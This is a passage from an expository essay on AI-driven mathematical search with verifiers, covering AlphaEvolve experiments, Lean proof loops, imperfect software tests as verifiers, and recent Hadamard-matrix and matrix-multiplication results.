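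The method still had limits, despite its speed. For MAX-3-CUT, the best gadgets gave a figure of 0.9649, which is weaker than the 0.9411 mathematicians had already reached with a different kind of proof. For the travelling salesman problem, brute force was fast enough, but the team first had to reorganise an existing proof so that a program could score a gadget on its own, which took more human work than any of their other results.

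### The same verifier with different proposers

Georgiev and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and varied the rest of AlphaEvolve, using the first autocorrelation constant as their test problem. Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the old record much sooner than runs with two, but cost more because they needed more calls to the language model in total.

They also compared 50 runs of a cheap model with 20 runs of one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result, so if the calls were of similar length, it cost 7% to 13% as much. However, it did not find the most elaborate constructions on the harder Nikodym problem.

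*Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search* (Ono Filho, 2026) tested one search loop with several models. The task was to find a probability distribution that maximizes the chance that three random draws sum to less than twice a fourth draw. The best known probability is 0.4007. A small model running on a laptop reached 0.3816 after 600 programs, and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.3872 at the same numerical resolution. Tripling the time each program could run added 0.0002. Changing the model made far more difference than giving each program more time, although the exact figures are uncertain because most come from single runs.

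Lean allows a similar comparison because its verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple loop in which a model edits a Lean file, reads the errors and, after each failed submission, summarises what it has learned. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 with a limit of $25 per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 66, with a limit below $9 per problem.

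The software between the model and Lean also matters. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in another simple loop but better in h1 at the same budget, because h1 let it use its tools and stored text more efficiently. Even when a check takes little compute to run, using it can take a lot if the model has to reread a long file after every error.

### Evolution against simpler searches

Elaborate evolutionary search may add little if the verifier and the model explain most of the results. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. Plain resampling, which draws independent programs and keeps the best, matched or beat the evolutionary method ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. Showing the model a random selection of earlier working programs,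 without favouring high scorers, matched or beat it on six.

The budget covered only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and it may also have been too small to show what evolutionary search can do. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, none of the three methods got beyond 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a much larger budget.

Changing the problem's formulation helped more than changing the search. On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, all three methods lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the verifier to accept a wider class of functions in a form that was easier to optimize, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This second improvement was about 20 times as large as the first, and it came from changing what the verifier scored rather than from running it faster.

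Peng and colleagues found a larger benefit from letting agents run experiments between official checks. On 12 problems of finding an equation that fits data, AgenticEvolve reached the required accuracy on all 12 with 316 official evaluations. Without experiments, the same system reached it on eight, with 3,988 evaluations and nearly twice the model cost. In one problem, the official fitting routine repeatedly converged on the wrong frequency for a wave. Agents that could experiment scanned the frequencies themselves, and two of the three submitted the exact equation on their first attempt. One agent without experiments needed 107 submissions to find it.

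These agents did more checking than the count of official evaluations shows, because they could score their own equations on the training data. In bin packing, where the official sequences were hidden, experiments still cut the average excess from 5.5–6.3% of bins to 3.4–4.5%, but multiplied the model cost by about 3 to 11.

### More samples and imperfect tests

By 2024, researchers had found that the share of tasks for which a model produces at least one right answer keeps rising as the number of samples grows by several orders of magnitude. To benefit from this, a user needs a verifier that can pick out the right answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied ordinary software tests as verifiers in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They sampled at least 200 programs for each task in the HumanEval benchmark, kept those that passed the benchmark's tests, and ran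 a much larger set of hidden tests on them.

Programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. A strong model's first attempt was sometimes more likely to be correct than a weak model's program that had passed the tests. In those cases, the weak model cannot match the strong model's accuracy by drawing more samples.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a correct program and subtracted up to eight for a wrong one that passed the verifier. The best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, because even a first attempt lost points on average.

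A made-up example shows why more attempts can hurt. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of being right on each of 50 easy tasks and a 0.1% chance on each of 50 hard tasks. Each attempt also has a 1% chance of being wrong but passing anyway, whatever the task. The model stops at the first program that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Right | False acceptances | Points if each costs 1 | Points if each costs 8 |
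|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 24 | 17 |
| 3 | 43 | 2 | 41 | 25 |
| 10 | 49 | 6 | 44 | 4 |
| 100 | 52 | 31 | 21 | −199 |

Nearly all the answers accepted late in sampling come from hard tasks, where a false acceptance is ten times as likely as a right answer. If one false acceptance cancels the benefit of ten right answers, sampling is worthwhile only when more than 10 in every 11 accepted answers are right.

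The models in this study are long out of date, but DeepSeek's prover showed the same pattern in 2026, when more false proofs passed a faulty Lean test as the prover made more attempts.

Noise in the scores has a similar effect. Gideoni and colleagues had search programs design sequences of language-model calls for answering competition questions, and scored each design on about 100 answers. The winning designs scored over ten percentage points lower on new questions, and did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Rechecking the best fifth of the designs on more answers fixed much of the problem, at about half the cost of testing every design on that many.

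### Cheap to check and still hard to find

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by four. For about 20 years the smallest unsettled size was 668. Checking a candidate of that size takes about 149 million multiplications of 1s and −1s, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. But Nagda and colleagues failed to find one with AlphaEvolve, and could not even get it to reproduce a matrix of size 428, although the construction was on the internet.

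On 12 August 2026 Levent Alpöge and two collaborators announced matrices for all 12 missing sizes below 2,000. Alpöge gave Claude part of the credit, according to the blog post *New Hadamard matrices* (2026), but the announcement did not explain the method. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues checked the matrices and worked out their structure in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (2026). Four sequences of 166 signs determine all of the size 668 matrix except a narrow border, which leaves 664 signs to choose instead of 446,224. At size 1,948, extra symmetry reduces the choice to 220 signs.

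The sequences for five of the matrices also have an unusually even frequency spectrum. Egan and colleagues estimate that at most one in 2^57 solutions with the same symmetry would have such an even spectrum by chance, which suggests that the search considered only sequences of this kind. Checking a solution took as little computation in 2005 as in 2026, so the breakthrough must have come from better candidates.

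In October 2026, 95 matrix sizes up to 10,000 were still open, the smallest being 2,396. A computer could also check a matrix of that size in a fraction of a second, so fast checking is not enough, at least not yet. Fast checking in Lean has not been enough either. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets listed as open, it settled eight.

Part of the difficulty is that a better score may not mean the search is closer to a solution. A program can count the pairs of rows in a matrix that break the rule, but a matrix with few such pairs may still be far from a valid one. In other problems, near misses give almost no information. A program looking for a factor of 8,633 can test each guess with one division, but the remainder doesn't show how close the guess is. Dividing by 13 leaves a remainder of 1 and dividing by 88 leaves 9, even though 88 is next to the factor 89 and 13 is far from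 it. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does very well when it can improve a smooth score step by step and sometimes struggles when it cannot.

### Successes that were costly to check

The largest recent advance in matrix multiplication came from a written proof, not from a search with an exact check that takes little compute. OpenAI's 2026 proof lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 9/4 (2.25). *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), by the complexity theorist Amir Shpilka, explains the proof to other experts.

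Another AI-written paper from that autumn gives a method for multiplying two *n*-digit binary numbers in a number of steps that grows more slowly than *n* log *n*, which most experts had thought impossible. Harvey (2026) discussed the method at length with an AI model and, in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the result plausible without having checked most of the details.

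These results count against the claim that a discovery must be easy to check. They are weaker evidence about training, because a model may learn to reason on many problems that are easy to check and then write a proof that only a specialist can judge. Wei's rule would still describe how that model learned.

### Which problems people try

Lists of discoveries provide little evidence about the verifier's law unless they also include failures. Suppose researchers try 900 problems whose solutions are easy to check and solve 90, and try 100 whose solutions are hard to check and solve 10. Then 90% of the solved problems have solutions that are easy to check, although the success rate is 10% in both groups. Researchers seldom publish their failures, but Nagda and colleagues did report their failed Hadamard search.

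Wei's own evidence has this weakness. Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that these were easy to check, but also that benchmarks without an objective, fast, scalable and low-noise check would struggle to become popular. Hard-to-check tasks are therefore largely missing from the evidence.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes a collection chosen so that a fairly simple program can check any solution. A commentary in *About FrontierMath* warns that constructions of this kind may be particularly suited to AI. Solutions to Erdős problems are often hard to verify, but Thomas Bloom roughly estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved three to five of the calibre of those in Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark.

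Counts like these also depend on what qualifies as an AI solution. Until September 2026, Epoch AI credited AI with solving one of its open problems only if the AI worked entirely on its own. It then added a "human + AI" label, after several people solved problems by directing an AI step by step. They probably would not have succeeded without the AI.
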